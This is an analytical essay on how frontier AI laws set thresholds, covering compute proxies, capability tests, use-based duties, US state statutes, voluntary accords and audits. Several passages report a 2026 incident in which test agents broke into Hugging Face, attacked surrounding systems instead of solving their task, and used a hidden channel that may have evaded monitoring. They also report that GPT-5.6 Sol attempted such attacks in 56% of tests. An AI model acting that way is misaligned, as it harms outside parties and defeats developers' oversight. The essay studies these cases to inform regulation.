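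Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation that went into training the model as a proxy. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, where one FLOP is a basic calculation such as a multiplication.

This proxy's main advantage is that a developer can calculate it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act, developers are expected to know before they finish training that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. A regulator can therefore start asking questions while the developer is still building the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that training on this scale needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track.

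But the proxy gets worse as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take, in two years:

10^26 / 3^2 = about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is only just above the EU's line. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the model would take:

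10^26 / 6^2 = about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

An equally capable model would then fall below the line, although it would be no less dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024, though it was small and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Models of this type also do better when they have more time to work on a question, which uses computation after training. Even the training computation is complicated to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include a failed training run or the computation another model used to produce the training data.

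The EU can correct such errors. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk category, and the article, as reproduced on activeMind.legal, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds. These provisions make computation a reasonable first filter, as long as the Commission notices the small models that deserve attention.

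### Testing for dangerous abilities

A law could avoid the proxy by tying duties to what a model does in tests. Some developers already have voluntary policies of this kind. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

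On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved its safeguards. It then limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This case is the best evidence for capability thresholds because the finding led to precautions before the public had the model.

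However, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what should follow. A legislature could copy the threshold into law, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A company that never asked experts to attack a browser could truthfully say it had no evidence that its model was Critical. The law could address this by requiring such tests for every model above a certain amount of computation. This would bring back computation as a proxy, but only to decide which models must be tested.

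A capability threshold also measures what a model can do, which may differ from what it is likely to do. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and no earlier model had received a Critical rating, so a rule that began at that level would not have covered the attack. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The test gave agents a very hard task, but they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model than Astra, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

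### Duties that follow the use

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. In their view, an invention affects society only after companies have turned it into products and people have adopted them. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan emphasised the big gap between models and products. He and Kapoor also deny that AI will suddenly have large effects once it reaches some capability threshold.

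If they are right, the best place for many safeguards is where people use the system. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email may be helping an honest salesman or a fraudster, and the text can be the same in both cases. An email provider that can see a million copies going out from a new account is better placed to stop the fraud than the model's developer.

The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. It requires risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as decisions about public benefits, no matter how much computation went into the system. Brazil's pension app would probably count as high-risk in Europe, although a capability threshold would never cover it. Josélia de Brito needed a reason for being refused and a quick appeal, and only the agency that used the app could provide them.

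Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules about use can be a heavy burden because so many people use AI. They criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for systems that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A bakery that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for its own post, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees it. The bill exempted small businesses, but not larger employers. A narrower definition of a decision could avoid this problem while still regulating use.

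Their other objection is harder to answer. A user usually cannot tell whether a model has learned to deceive people, because that would happen in training. Making a hospital or bank responsible for discovering it would repeat the mistake of giving a reviewer a duty without the information she needs.

### Duties that follow the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer this figure only as an illustration.

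Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two industries that American law regulates differently. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the pills in a sealed packet do not normally become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its management. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank starts to manage its money badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because people rely on it to keep monitoring its models, fixing weaknesses and protecting its systems long after release.

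Supervising the company also covers risks that do not come from one powerful model. A developer might let a spy steal a new training method, run hundreds of small models together, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A rule about each model's computation could miss all of these, and a rule about customers' use could miss most.

The approach works best while only a few rich companies can build dangerous models. If efficiency keeps improving, a company that spends $50 million might eventually build one too. The sample law would not cover that company, or someone who downloads a free model and removes its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so their proposal would not have helped de Brito.

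A threshold based on revenue creates another gap. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research and earns $100 million from customers. It would meet the $1 billion spending test but would not count as large under the laws American states have passed, which define size by revenue.

### What the newest state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have laws for developers of the most advanced models, with duties that depend on both the model's training compute and the company's revenue. The laws apply to "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

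New York originally defined a large developer by how much it spent on computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a report on the model and on the developer's assessment of those risks. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the risks covered in Illinois include expert help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or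 cause more than $1 billion of damage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

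California and Illinois also require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life, and they protect employees who report certain dangers.

These fines are small. For a company that only just qualifies as large, the highest would be:

$3 million / $500 million = 0.6% of a year's revenue

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so people who suffer harm cannot sue under it. The state can therefore call developers to account under the law, but victims still have to rely on negligence or product liability.

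A larger weakness is that the developer decides what its framework promises. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A developer could comply with the law by writing a vague framework and following it. But a public framework gives outsiders something specific to criticise, and the states prohibit misleading statements about it.

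### Dangerous tests before release

Supporters of use-based rules can argue that a system needs more supervision as its operational influence grows. The Brazilian pension app supports them. At the 10.94% fault rate that the audit court found, every million automatic refusals would include:

1,000,000 × 0.1094 = 109,400 faulty ones

A much more capable model that ten researchers use in a laboratory would normally do far less damage than a weaker model that many pensioners use, even if it made more mistakes per task. A law that based duties only on capability would send inspectors to the laboratory and do nothing for the pensioners.

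The incidents of 2026 complicate this argument because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. No customer was using them for a sensitive purpose, so a duty triggered by use would not yet have applied. Rules that apply only once a product is released have the same problem. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a developer uses only for research or development before putting them on the European market.

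The state laws apply to internal use, but they might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and financial damage only if it exceeds $1 billion, the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face apparently caused neither.

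The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The agents' hidden channel might have qualified, but only if their behaviour also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer had not designed the test to provoke deception. California's definition, already in force in July, is almost identical. A company with good lawyers could argue at length over whether it had to report.

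The reporting deadline would not have solved the problem either, since it starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI found out from the victim. A duty to monitor tests would have done more good than a shorter deadline. The Illinois bill comes closest to such a duty. It requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including models that get around oversight, and requires regular summaries of those risks for the state, but the developer would still choose how closely to monitor.

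Influence remains a useful guide if it includes what a system can reach during a test. About 700 agents with a route to the internet had considerable influence over Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had not released them as a product. A developer that ran the same test on a network with no outside connection would deserve less supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the incident to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. Rules that apply only after release would leave those risks to the company's judgement.

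### Promises that companies can withdraw

Developers have also accepted duties voluntarily, without a threshold that triggers them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The provision for an auditor goes further than California's law, which doesn't require one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit.

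A voluntary promise can still have legal effects, as California's deception claim against OpenAI shows. The threat of such a claim gives companies a reason to keep the promises they publish, but also to publish fewer.

Developers can also change their own safety commitments. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

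The best defence of this change is that a pause by one careful company could let a less careful one overtake it. If so, that is a good argument for a law that binds all developers, because none can safely make the promise alone. The present state laws would not have prevented the change, though. A large developer in Illinois will be able to remove a similar pledge from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody will have the power to block the removal.

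Developers can exercise real restraint voluntarily. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed a larger training run until 28 August, apparently without an order from any court or regulator. But the company also decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume, and it might face more pressure from investors or rivals next time.

Government control does not guarantee clear duties either. In a report on federal policy, ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models on the basis of unspecified criteria. If that is accurate, developers could not prepare to meet the criteria, and the public could not judge whether officials had applied them fairly.

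### Whether audits change what companies do

California took a more cautious approach to auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must develop, by January 2028, a way of approving "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

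That rule could give developers a reason to pay for an audit, because passing a serious one could help them show reasonable care, and refusing might make them look careless. A designed scheme would then work through ordinary negligence law instead of replacing it.

The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors through a public registry that the state must create by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must avoid financial interests that could affect their judgement, and they cannot negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

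Illinois already requires annual audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. The earlier text of the bill would give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs and stop the developer from making payment depend on the result. The public will see a redacted report. However, a compliance audit will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own framework. The auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it promised without checking whether those were the right tests.

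No one can yet say whether these audits will change how AI developers behave, because the first compulsory ones have not happened. Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors' incentives matter a great deal. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

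Audits have also changed software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which was not in the first audit, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group. The companies may have improved partly because they knew which test to prepare for. They also had a simple measure to improve, whereas nobody has a simple measure of the risk that an agent will escape from a test.

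A compulsory audit can easily achieve less. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Many of the others may not have used a tool the law covered, but employers largely decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, so outsiders could not tell who was breaking it.

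Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, calling the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. The Chamber represents employers and has an interest in fewer rules, but several British banks reported a similar problem with yearly certificates for junior staff, which they described as a formality.

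The lack of standards is a good reason to keep an auditor's conclusions modest, but a weaker reason to have no audits. An auditor can check whether a company's monitoring would detect an escaping agent even if it cannot certify that the model is safe. The Gujarat experiment points to a more specific problem in Illinois, where the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment and as steamboat owners did with their inspectors after 1838. The rule against paying for a good result removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year will still have a reason to write the report the developer would prefer.
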